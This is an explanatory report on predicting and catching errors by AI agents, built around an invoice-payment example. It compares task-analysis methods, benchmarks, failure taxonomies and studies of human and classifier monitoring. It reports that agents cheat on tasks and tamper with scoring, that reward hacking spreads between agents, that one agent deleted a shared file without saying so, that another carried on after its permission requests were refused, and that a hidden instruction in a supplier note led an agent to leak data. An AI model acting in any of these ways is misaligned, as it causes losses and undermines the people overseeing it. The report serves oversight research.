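H, M, FA and CR are the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. A perfect score is again 1, but guessing gives about 0 instead of 0.5. The landing predictions in the table above score 0.76 on the sensitivity index but only 0.46 on this scale. Applying the formula to the other engineers' results gives values between about 0.2 and 0.5, which many people would also call weak to moderate. SHERPA's higher numbers are therefore not evidence that it predicts errors better than STPA.

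The tests also compared predictions with different standards. Harris and colleagues used errors that pilots remembered, whereas the Net-HARMS test used an expert's "gold standard" analysis. Agreement with an expert is weaker evidence, because the expert may have missed something too.

McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* and found that STPA came closest to a benchmark analysis. However, a different analyst applied each method, so the result may reflect the skill of the analyst who used STPA.

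Analysts disagree even when they don't have to find the problems themselves. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety and human factors practitioners analysed a fatal collision between an automated Uber vehicle and a pedestrian twice, four weeks apart. They used three methods, including STAMP-CAST, which applies the theory behind STPA to accidents that have already happened. The researchers supplied the contributory factors, and the practitioners had to classify or connect them. Reliability was weak to moderate for every method. STAMP-CAST produced significantly better agreement between analysts than the other two, although only ten of the practitioners took part in that comparison.

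### Combining several analysts

If individual analysts miss different errors, combining their lists should help. When Harris and colleagues pooled their engineers' predictions, the combined list covered 52 of the 57 types of error that pilots had reported, with only four false alarms, and the index rose above 0.9.

That figure probably overstates the gain. Every engineer made at least 27 false alarms, so a combined list of the same predictions could not contain only four false alarms. The pooled scores are also based on 240 possible errors and nearly all the individual scores on about 373, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

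A later study, *Predicting pilot error* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2009), compared four methods that analysts used to predict pilots' errors in an approach and landing task. The methods included SHERPA and the Human Error Template (HET), which was newly designed for predicting pilot error. Pooling predictions across analysts and methods gave better results than any of the three methods other than HET, but HET alone did better still. A list of error modes that fits the work may therefore help as much as extra analysts. For AI agents, a deployer could start such a list from the errors in saved trajectories.

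In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode also found that individuals performed poorly with Net-HARMS, but that pooling their analyses brought the results much closer to an expert analysis that two of the researchers had prepared. Subject matter experts judged that the false alarms might be credible risks.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses increases false alarms as well as hits. Figures from the flight deck study allow a rough calculation of this effect. At the second attempt, the engineers' overall hit rate was about 65% and their false alarm rate about 22%. Suppose three such analysts work independently.

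| Rule for keeping a prediction | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst alone | 65% | 22% | 0.72 |
| At least one of three predicted it | 96% | 53% | 0.72 |
| At least two of three predicted it | 72% | 12% | 0.80 |

Real analysts who share a task tree and a list of error modes would not be fully independent, so the changes would probably be smaller. The index is also a poor guide for choosing a rule, because keeping every prediction does not improve the score in the table, even though it reduces the share of missed errors from 35% to 4%. A deployer might keep every prediction of a critical error, even if only one analyst made it, and require agreement for minor errors.

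### Language models as analysts

A language model could serve as an additional analyst at little cost. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, mention earlier work in which ChatGPT suggested equipment failures that human analysts might overlook. They gave Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, the more demanding job of carrying out a human reliability analysis with IDHEAS-ECA, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method with a strict sequence of steps.

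The model wrote two scenarios in which a tube bursts in a nuclear plant's steam generator. One was straightforward, and the other added equipment failures and a smaller crew. Then it analysed what the operators might get wrong, and two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

The language model's scenarios contained realistic procedures and instrument readings, and it correctly identified the critical human actions. But it skipped several required steps, including the timeline and the task analysis, and started with a list of six failures. It listed failure to cool the reactor and failure to reduce its pressure separately, although operators alternate between the two actions and each affects the other. The model also mixed in terms from other methods and named the "dominant" failure modes before anyone had calculated a probability. Hildebrandt and Arigi conclude that such an analysis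 is unsuitable for safety-critical use, but that language models could help with scenarios and early ideas.

The study covers one model from 2025, and newer models may follow the method more closely. It had no human comparison group, and students struggle with task analysis too, so it does not show that a novice would have done better than the model. The risk for deployers is that a model asked for a SHERPA table of the invoice job may produce a convincing one without first working out the goals, and leave out the change of bank details. Asking for the task tree first, and checking it with the bookkeeper, would make this omission easier to notice.

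A follow-up paper, *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026), proposes a "contract" for each step of an analysis. The contract specifies what information the model needs before it starts, which sources it may use and what it must produce. The model has to label claims that lack support, and a person reviews the output before it becomes part of the accepted analysis. For the invoice job, a model could list the month-end comparison as a chance of recovery only if an approved source showed that the bookkeeper actually makes it. Otherwise it would have to report a gap.

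Hildebrandt illustrates the proposal with an example but does not test it, and says that more research is needed on whether it reduces unsupported claims. It would be easy to try one part by giving the model a case with a necessary procedure missing and seeing whether it reports the gap or invents an answer. Hildebrandt also warns that a fully completed form can inspire false confidence, and that several agents built on the same model can share blind spots.

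The same problem could arise if one model both processes the invoices and predicts the errors. A model that does not recognise the danger of calling a phone number given in the request might call it when processing an invoice and also leave that error out of the table. A person or a different model should therefore do at least one of the analyses.

### Testing predictions about an agent

None of these studies compared an analyst's predictions with the errors of an AI agent. Most of the evidence comes from small groups of newly trained analysts, and Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon helped write much of it. The results give some reason to prefer a structured method to general knowledge, but no basis for expecting an index of 0.7 on an agent's workflow.

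Deployers can run such a test themselves by writing down the predicted errors, running the agent in a copy of the payment system and counting the hits and misses. They would have to add forged requests, blurred scans and other rare cases deliberately, because a run of ordinary invoices would contain too few of them. Stanton and Baber could stop at 75 purchases because a larger study of ticket machines had found no new types of error after that number. But 75 invoices, about two months' work at forty a month, would include perhaps one request to change bank details, probably a genuine one. The prediction that the agent will call a forger would then look like a false alarm, because the test contained no forged request.

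Even a good score in such a test would not validate a ranking by p × c. Harris and colleagues deliberately tested only whether analysts could identify errors, noting that the US Federal Aviation Administration, in its guidance, doubts that anyone can reliably quantify crew error. To check a ranking, a deployer also needs to count how often each error occurs under realistic conditions and separately estimate how much harm it does.

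Harris and colleagues argue that a safety-critical industry should accept more false alarms in return for more hits. This is reasonable when the analyst is deciding what to test, because a false alarm adds only a few extra runs. If the deployer turned every prediction into a checkpoint without testing it, a reviewer would have to deal with each false alarm every month.

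## What current agent evaluations measure, and what they leave out

Task analysts predict how an agent might fail, whereas AI developers and independent testers run the agent on set tasks and record what happens. Some evaluations measure what share of tasks an agent completes or how long a task it can manage, and others measure how often it cheats. The evaluations closest to task analysis examine records of failed runs to find what went wrong and at which step.

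### Success on whole tasks

Most benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking) score the finished job. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format, in which each task has an instruction, a simulated environment, a reference solution and a set of tests for the result. If a task is to pay 40 invoices and the marking is pass-or-fail, an agent that pays 39 correctly and gets one wrong receives the same score as an agent that does nothing.

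Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 of the benchmarks, with two harnesses per model and three attempts at each task. The roughly 318,000 runs cost more than $300,000 in computing. Leading models score above 90% on 13 of the 54 benchmarks, so the researchers also selected 82 harder tasks. The best combination, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 28.0% of these. Another benchmark, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which agents must follow an organisation's rules while their responsibilities change. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and that 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Success rates depend so much on the choice of tasks that a deployer can't assume a published rate will hold for work on invoices.

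Faults in the test cause some recorded failures. When Shi and colleagues had people inspect the hardest candidate tasks, they rejected about a third as broken. In four of the rejected tasks, the simulation never produced the events that the marking program required, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe similar problems in benchmarks reviewed by the research group Epoch AI. Of the eight it reviewed, Epoch verified one, graded three as flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

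Epoch also tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marks the results by the standards it applies to employees. An output's score is the share of items it satisfies on a marking list. In October 2026 the best two models averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those outputs. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that in November none of six models met the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

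A marking list gives more detail than a single pass or fail, but it still covers only the finished work. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A person checking the set-up could have fixed the mistake by changing one number before the experiment started, but the marker saw it only in the conclusions.

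Whole-task scores are more useful for choosing an agent. Shi and colleagues found that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and that the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of harness. They selected 12 benchmarks and found that the ranking of models on every other benchmark correlated at 0.7 or more with the ranking on one of the 12. A deployer who ran more benchmarks would therefore learn little more about which agent is better, and nothing about which part of the invoice job a person should check.

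### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, times people on a range of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes. In a simple form, the curve is:

P / (1 − P) = (h / t)^b

P is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

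Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and b is 1. It would succeed at 67% of four-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than five minutes. An agent with a long horizon may therefore still be unreliable at much shorter tasks, and few companies would accept a 50% success rate when processing payments.

A task's length is also a poor measure of its risk. Matching forty invoices might take a clerk a day and confirming a change of bank details ten minutes, but a mistake in confirming the bank details can lose the company £20,000. A time horizon measured on one kind of work may also not apply to another. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, cite METR's horizons as evidence that AI can do software tasks relevant to AI research. But when they asked agents to discover a new training technique, the best attempts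 achieved only 15% of the improvement from a recent human invention.

### Rates of misconduct

Other tests count the runs in which an agent does something it shouldn't, whether or not it finishes the job. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of such tests. It includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

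Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

An average over scenarios can hide where the cheating happens. A rate of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheats a little in every scenario, or that it cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If that scenario resembled editing a purchase order to remove a mismatch, the average would badly understate the danger for the invoice job. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a deployer can look for the closest match, but each test is repeated five times, so the estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval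 from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Cheating can also inflate success rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 trajectories from 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average. Excluding passes that involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, lowers the figure to 26.1%. Telling the models that cheating meant automatic failure, and listing the forbidden behaviour, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under one of the stricter prompts. Deployers who rely on a written prohibition should therefore test whether it works with their model.

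### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose a company tests two agents on 100 invoice runs each, and each agent fails ten times.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 90 | 90 |
| Errors costing £40 | 10 | 9 |
| Errors costing £20,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Total loss | £400 | £20,360 |

The two agents have the same success rate, but B loses about fifty times as much money. Recording the cost of each failure would show this difference, but the company still couldn't tell where to put a checkpoint without also knowing which subtask each loss came from.

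Suppose B's £40 errors are wrong matches between invoices and orders, and its £20,000 error put a forger's bank account on file. The company can afford one checkpoint, which we assume catches every error at the step where it is placed. A checkpoint at matching would raise the success rate from 90% to 99% and save £360, while one at the change of bank details would raise it only to 91% but save £20,000. A company that chose by success rate would put the checkpoint at matching, where it saves far less money.

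Some collections of failures do grade the harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts and uses a language model to label them. It grades the harm as negligible in 40.7% of the reports and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. The collection also doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so a deployer can use it to learn what kinds of harm occur but can't estimate p for any of them.

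### Failure taxonomies

To learn why runs fail, researchers read the trajectories and sort the failures into types. In 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which classifies failures in jobs that several agents share. Experts developed the categories by reading 150 trajectories closely, and refined the definitions until different people applied them in much the same way. A language model then labelled a larger set of trajectories.

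MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists most of them with their frequencies. Repeating earlier steps without progress accounts for 15.7% of failures, disobeying the task instructions for 11.8%, incorrect verification for 9.1% and failing to ask for clarification for 6.8%. MAST resembles SHERPA's list of error modes, but SHERPA's modes come from human work and the analyst applies them before anything has gone wrong. Incorrect verification has obvious counterparts among SHERPA's checking errors, but repeating steps without progress has no obvious counterpart, so an analyst who used only SHERPA might leave it out.

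*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) connects the three groups of failures to places for human judgement. It links failures of system design to the instructions and roles that people give the agents, misalignment between agents to the handovers, and failures of verification to the criteria for accepting the finished work. This is the closest the literature on failure taxonomies comes to placing checkpoints. It narrows the options but doesn't settle which to choose, because a workflow may have twenty handovers and a frequent type of failure can do little harm.

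Such counts are only as good as the labels. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts who developed MAST reached a κ of 0.88. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that MAST's language model had an accuracy of 94% and a κ of 0.77 when compared with the experts. These two figures are consistent if chance alone would produce about 74% agreement. That is plausible because any one failure mode is absent from most trajectories, so an annotator who always answered "absent" would often be right.

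Other researchers have found less agreement. Shi and colleagues had two people label 200 failed trajectories with 12 failure modes, and κ was 0.66 overall and below 0.5 for six of the modes. Their AI judge, which later labeled 6,028 trajectories, reached 0.51 against the human labels. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several AI judges received the same final answer and correct answer but disagreed about the cause of failure. That study also found that faulty runs often finish without an error message, so a deployer who reads only crashed runs will miss many failures.

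Failure taxonomies also depend on which systems were studied. According to *ToMAS* (2026), the MAST data come from seven frameworks, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, running models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, which are well behind current ones. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and hold private information, as an invoice agent and a supplier's agent would. Some of the failure modes it describes have no equivalent in MAST.

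### Finding the decisive step

A failure mode describes what went wrong, but a deployer also needs to know where it happened. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for testing whether language models can find the agent and step responsible for a failure. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web.

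Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. For agent i at step t:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if the run failed and would have succeeded with that step corrected, and 0 otherwise

The steps before t stay the same, and the later steps change to follow from the correction. If several errors are decisive, the earliest gets the label. Suppose an invoice agent misspells a supplier's name in its notes at step 12, takes a telephone number from a forged request at step 31 and pays the forger at step 50. Correcting the spelling would not have prevented the payment, but using the number on file at step 31 would have, so step 31 gets the label.

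Three experts labelled the failures by reading the records and judging what would have happened. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, because they sometimes had to revisit the websites an agent had used to see whether the missing information was there. Each expert was uncertain about 15–30% of their own labels. They discussed these until all three were persuaded, then checked one another's work. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) used a similar procedure and ended with unanimous labels, but agreement reached through discussion doesn't show that three other experts would have chosen the same steps.

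*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives some idea of how much people might differ when they label failures. Three people independently labelled 536 failures, and a fourth examined the evidence and made the final decision. All three initial annotators fully supported the final label in 34.89% of cases, and none of them did in 18.66%. The standard was strict because a label included the types of failure, the main type and its exact location.

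Experts with different ideas of the right strategy can reasonably blame different steps for a failure, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the views of several experts. In the forged request, one expert might blame the telephone number, and another might blame the agent's failure to notice that the request arrived just before a large payment. Both answers are useful to a deployer because each suggests a place for a safeguard.

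In 2025, language models were bad at finding which agent had made an error and at which step. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the whole record at once, showed it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for finding the step was right in 14.2%. On the one hand-built system, no method found the right step in more than 8.77% of cases. Current models are much more capable and probably do better, but it is unclear by how much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a November study of where errors enter long runs, relied on Claude alone to label 96 trajectories. Claude rated its confidence high for 38 of them, medium for 55 and low for two. An automatic check found that every record had the right format, but it did not test whether Claude had picked the right steps.

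A deployer who wants to use a model for this work can measure its accuracy directly. The deployer could change one digit of an account number at a known step in a copy of the payment system, let the run continue, and ask the model to find the error. A few dozen such tests would be a better guide to how far to trust the model on invoices than a score on web searches.

Even correctly labeling the decisive step isn't enough to decide where to put a checkpoint, because a reviewer at that step may have no evidence of the error. If the agent misreads the amount on a blurred invoice, the mistake may become obvious only later, when the amount doesn't match the purchase order.

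### How the two approaches compare

| | Task analysis | Agent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | A subtask and its error modes | A whole task, a run or, in trajectory diagnosis, a step |
| **Source of data** | Documents, interviews and expert judgement | Recorded runs of the agent |
| **Consequences** | The analyst estimates the cost of each error | Most scores count every failure equally |
| **Rare events** | The analyst can include them, if somebody thinks of them | Absent unless testers stage them or run the agent very many times |
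| **Cost** | Mainly the time of analysts and experienced staff | About a dollar for an automatic run, and perhaps half an hour of an expert's time to diagnose a failure |
| **Ageing with new models** | Goals and costs last, but probabilities do not | Results apply to one version, and better models outgrow the tasks |
| **Repeatability** | Weak to moderate agreement between analysts | Testers can rerun the tests, but results vary by chance and labels vary between annotators |

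Evaluations are valuable because they record what agents actually do. Analysts have had only modest success predicting what even people will do, and agents do things that few analysts would think of. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. If the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

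An analyst working from the invoice tree probably wouldn't predict that other agents could learn to cheat from rejected work. Once the experiment has revealed the problem, the analyst can easily add a remedy. For example, if an agent edits a purchase order to clear a mismatch, the company should keep that trajectory out of any record that other agents read.

Reading trajectories can also reveal error modes for a particular subtask. Shi and colleagues noticed that Gemini models rely heavily on web searches and sometimes replace a correct answer with conflicting information they find online. In subtask 4.2.1, such an agent might have the supplier's correct telephone number on file but use one from a forger's website instead. For this subtask, the SHERPA table for the invoice job lists only the error of using a number taken from the request itself.

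Tests can reveal such errors only under the conditions their designers included. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe an agent that had to speed up a program for storing data. Its version was six times as fast because it didn't store anything. It still passed every test, because the test data followed a predictable pattern and the program could regenerate each value on request. The researchers had never stated that the program must keep what users gave it. They add that people often discover requirements late, and may see the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Estimating costs before the agent starts work is meant to help people discover these requirements sooner.

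### Estimating p from an agent's logs

Task analysis and agent evaluation complement each other. Task analysis provides the list of subtasks and the cost c of each error, and evaluation can provide the probability p of each error if the deployer organises the agent's logs by subtask.

The deployer first tags every logged step with the subtask it serves. A language model can do most of the tagging, and tools such as *Annotrace* (2026), a workbench for labelling trajectories step by step, help people to check it. Steps that fit no subtask go to a person. The deployer then decides whether the agent succeeded at each subtask, using the feedback column of the task tree. For a match, the test is whether items, quantities and prices agree. Finally:

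p = failed attempts at the subtask / all attempts at the subtask

Calculating an error rate requires successful runs as well as failed ones, because both contain opportunities for error. *Ask Your Advisor* applies MAST only to failed trajectories, which is reasonable for studying why runs fail, but a deployer who did the same would not count the opportunities in successful runs. They would also miss errors that happened to do no harm, such as failing to confirm a change of bank details that turned out to be genuine.

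The count may need correcting for errors the labelling model misses. In *MASIF* (2026), two people audited a model's labels of process failures in 45 trajectories. Of the 73 labels they both reviewed, each independently kept 64. They also found 21 failures the model had missed, five of which both people noticed. If all 21 were real, the model had missed about 22% of the total. At that rate, 14 logged matching errors would mean about 18 actual ones.

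The table below uses invented logs for one year of the invoice job. The costs come from the earlier ranking of errors, and there is no correction for missed errors. The upper limit is the highest p at which a result this good would still occur in one year out of twenty.

| Error | Attempts | Failures | Estimated p | Upper limit for p | Monthly loss at the estimate | Monthly loss at the upper limit |
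|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong match between invoice and order | 480 | 14 | 2.9% | 4.5% | £47 | £72 |
| Wrong amount on a large payment | 48 | 0 | 0% | 6.1% | £0 | £730 |
| Forger's account goes on file | 6 | 0 | 0% | 39% | £0 | £3,900 |

If the company ranked these errors by estimated loss, matching would come first and the forged account would seem to carry no risk. Ranking them by the upper limits would reverse the order. Neither ranking is reliable for the two rarer errors, because six requests provide almost no information about an event that might happen once in fifty. Logs can replace the analyst's guess within a few months for common subtasks, but the guess remains the better starting point for rare ones.

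A simple formula shows how many attempts a deployer would need. If an error has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

upper limit for p ≈ 3 / n

So an agent that completes 300 attempts without failing may still have a failure rate of nearly 1%. The approximation works well for large n, but for the six requests in the table it would give 50% instead of 39%.

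At one request to change bank details every two months, 300 attempts would take 50 years. The company can instead stage 300 forged requests in a copy of the payment system, and might finish in a day. Even if the agent resists all of them, its failure rate per forged request could still be 1%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often forged requests arrive, which the company can't learn by testing the agent. If one in ten of the requests it receives is forged, the expected loss is at most about £10 a month, below the £25 it was willing to accept. If half are forged, the loss could be £50 a month, and the agent would have to resist 600 staged forgeries without a failure to bring that limit down to £25.

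The rule also holds only if the attempts are independent and resemble the real cases, so 300 copies of one forged email would not be enough. The deployer should vary the sender, wording, documents and timing, and include the tricks that experienced clerks described in their interviews.

A new version of the model makes the old count less informative. Sobel (2026), in *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, compared two versions of Claude on 26 coding tasks for the data company Snorkel AI. The newer version solved 71% of them at the first attempt, up from 53%, and command-line failures in the middle of a run nearly disappeared. But an update that improves the overall score could still make the agent worse at a rare subtask, so the deployer should still repeat the staged requests.

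## Whether a reviewer catches the error

The comparison of two checkpoints in the invoice job assumed that the reviewer catches every error, but real reviewers miss many, even when the checkpoint is in the right place.

### The detection rate

The detection rate, D, is the share of errors reaching a checkpoint that the reviewer catches:

D = errors caught / errors that reach the checkpoint

If catching an error prevents its whole cost, the loss that remains is:

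remaining loss = loss without the checkpoint × (1 − D)

In the invoice job, the expected loss from putting a forger's account on file was £200 a month. To reduce that to the £25 a month the company is willing to accept, a reviewer would have to catch 87.5% of these errors. In a large experiment by Anthropic, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the checkpoint would save the company £27 a month, reducing the expected loss to £173. It would save even less if the bookkeeper compared the ledger less carefully because somebody else was now checking.

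A fair test of a reviewer measures both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which is how often the reviewer rejects correct work. On detection rate alone, a reviewer who rejects every payment would get a perfect score, even though no supplier would get paid.

Rejecting an action must also stop it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what agents may do, one interviewee refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the limits those refusals had set.

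### Why people are poor monitors

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that the operator's skills and awareness of the situation fade as the machine does more. Operators are therefore least prepared when they have to take over.

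People are also bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. A reviewer who approves one correct payment after another is in a similar position.

Later research described automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People also monitor a system less closely once it has proved reliable, and are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. These problems need different remedies. For example, a break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't help one who has never learned what a forged request looks like.

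### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test so far of how well people catch an agent's dangerous actions. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The agent never ran this command, so approving it did no harm.

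The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
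|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column covers the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Testers caught six of them, about 5%, so having a person check whatever the classifier allows would raise the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Human reviewers may add more in other kinds of work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of developers who supervise coding agents, reports that developers leave much of the routine review to other agents but still review the work themselves, because they find that agents and humans catch different types of errors. A classifier can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it may not detect that a harmless-looking change isn't what the customer asked for.

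The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the research on vigilance. But testers who click quickly see more prompts, so part of the fall could be because careless testers were more common among those who reached the fiftieth.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to real work. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and people may look harder at a command that could delete their own files. But the testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still miss about 59%.

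Anthropic also sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It gives no false alarm rate for either side, so the experiment does not show how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Willison (2026) fully accepts that constant approval requests wear people out. But he notes that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

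Some evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

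### Plans and single permissions

In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, since it is easier to see how a plan relates to what the user wants than how a line of code does.

A higher rejection rate is not proof of better detection, however. Suppose a user reviews a hundred commands, one of them dangerous, and rejects three. The rejection rate is 3% whether the three include the dangerous command or are all safe. Many plans may also deserve rejection for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because the user has thought of a better approach.

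A reviewer who checks only the plan also hasn't checked how the agent carries it out. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied experienced developers who use coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues report that some of them treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the invoice job, a plan that includes "confirm the new account with a known contact" would look right even if the agent then called the forger.

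A single permission request often gives people little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts they would otherwise have to answer. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the code in that file will do.

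### What the approval screen shows

Better information does help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a case much like the invoice job. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer can't see the problem from the request alone.

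Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions on cases like this, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests caught | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
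| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. People did better with the last screen than with the log, but the difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they did equally badly with both and approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. The statements in the study were always correct, but in a separate test, the software that would have to produce them found 89.2% of violations, so a real reviewer would sometimes get no warning.

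The refusals would become a problem outside the laboratory, where far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe. Suppose ten in a thousand are. At the rates for the last screen, a reviewer would catch about eight of them and refuse about 140 legitimate requests. Colleagues would complain, and the reviewer would probably become more lenient and catch fewer unsafe requests.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher detection rate than Anthropic found, although the participants had no background in software. Thirty-four of them approved or denied all 18 actions of an assistant during a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, and people blocked 59.6% of these while allowing 94.1% of the actions the task required. The screen described every action in plain language, there were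 few prompts, and more than a third of them should have been refused. These conditions probably made the task easier than spotting one bad command in a long coding session.

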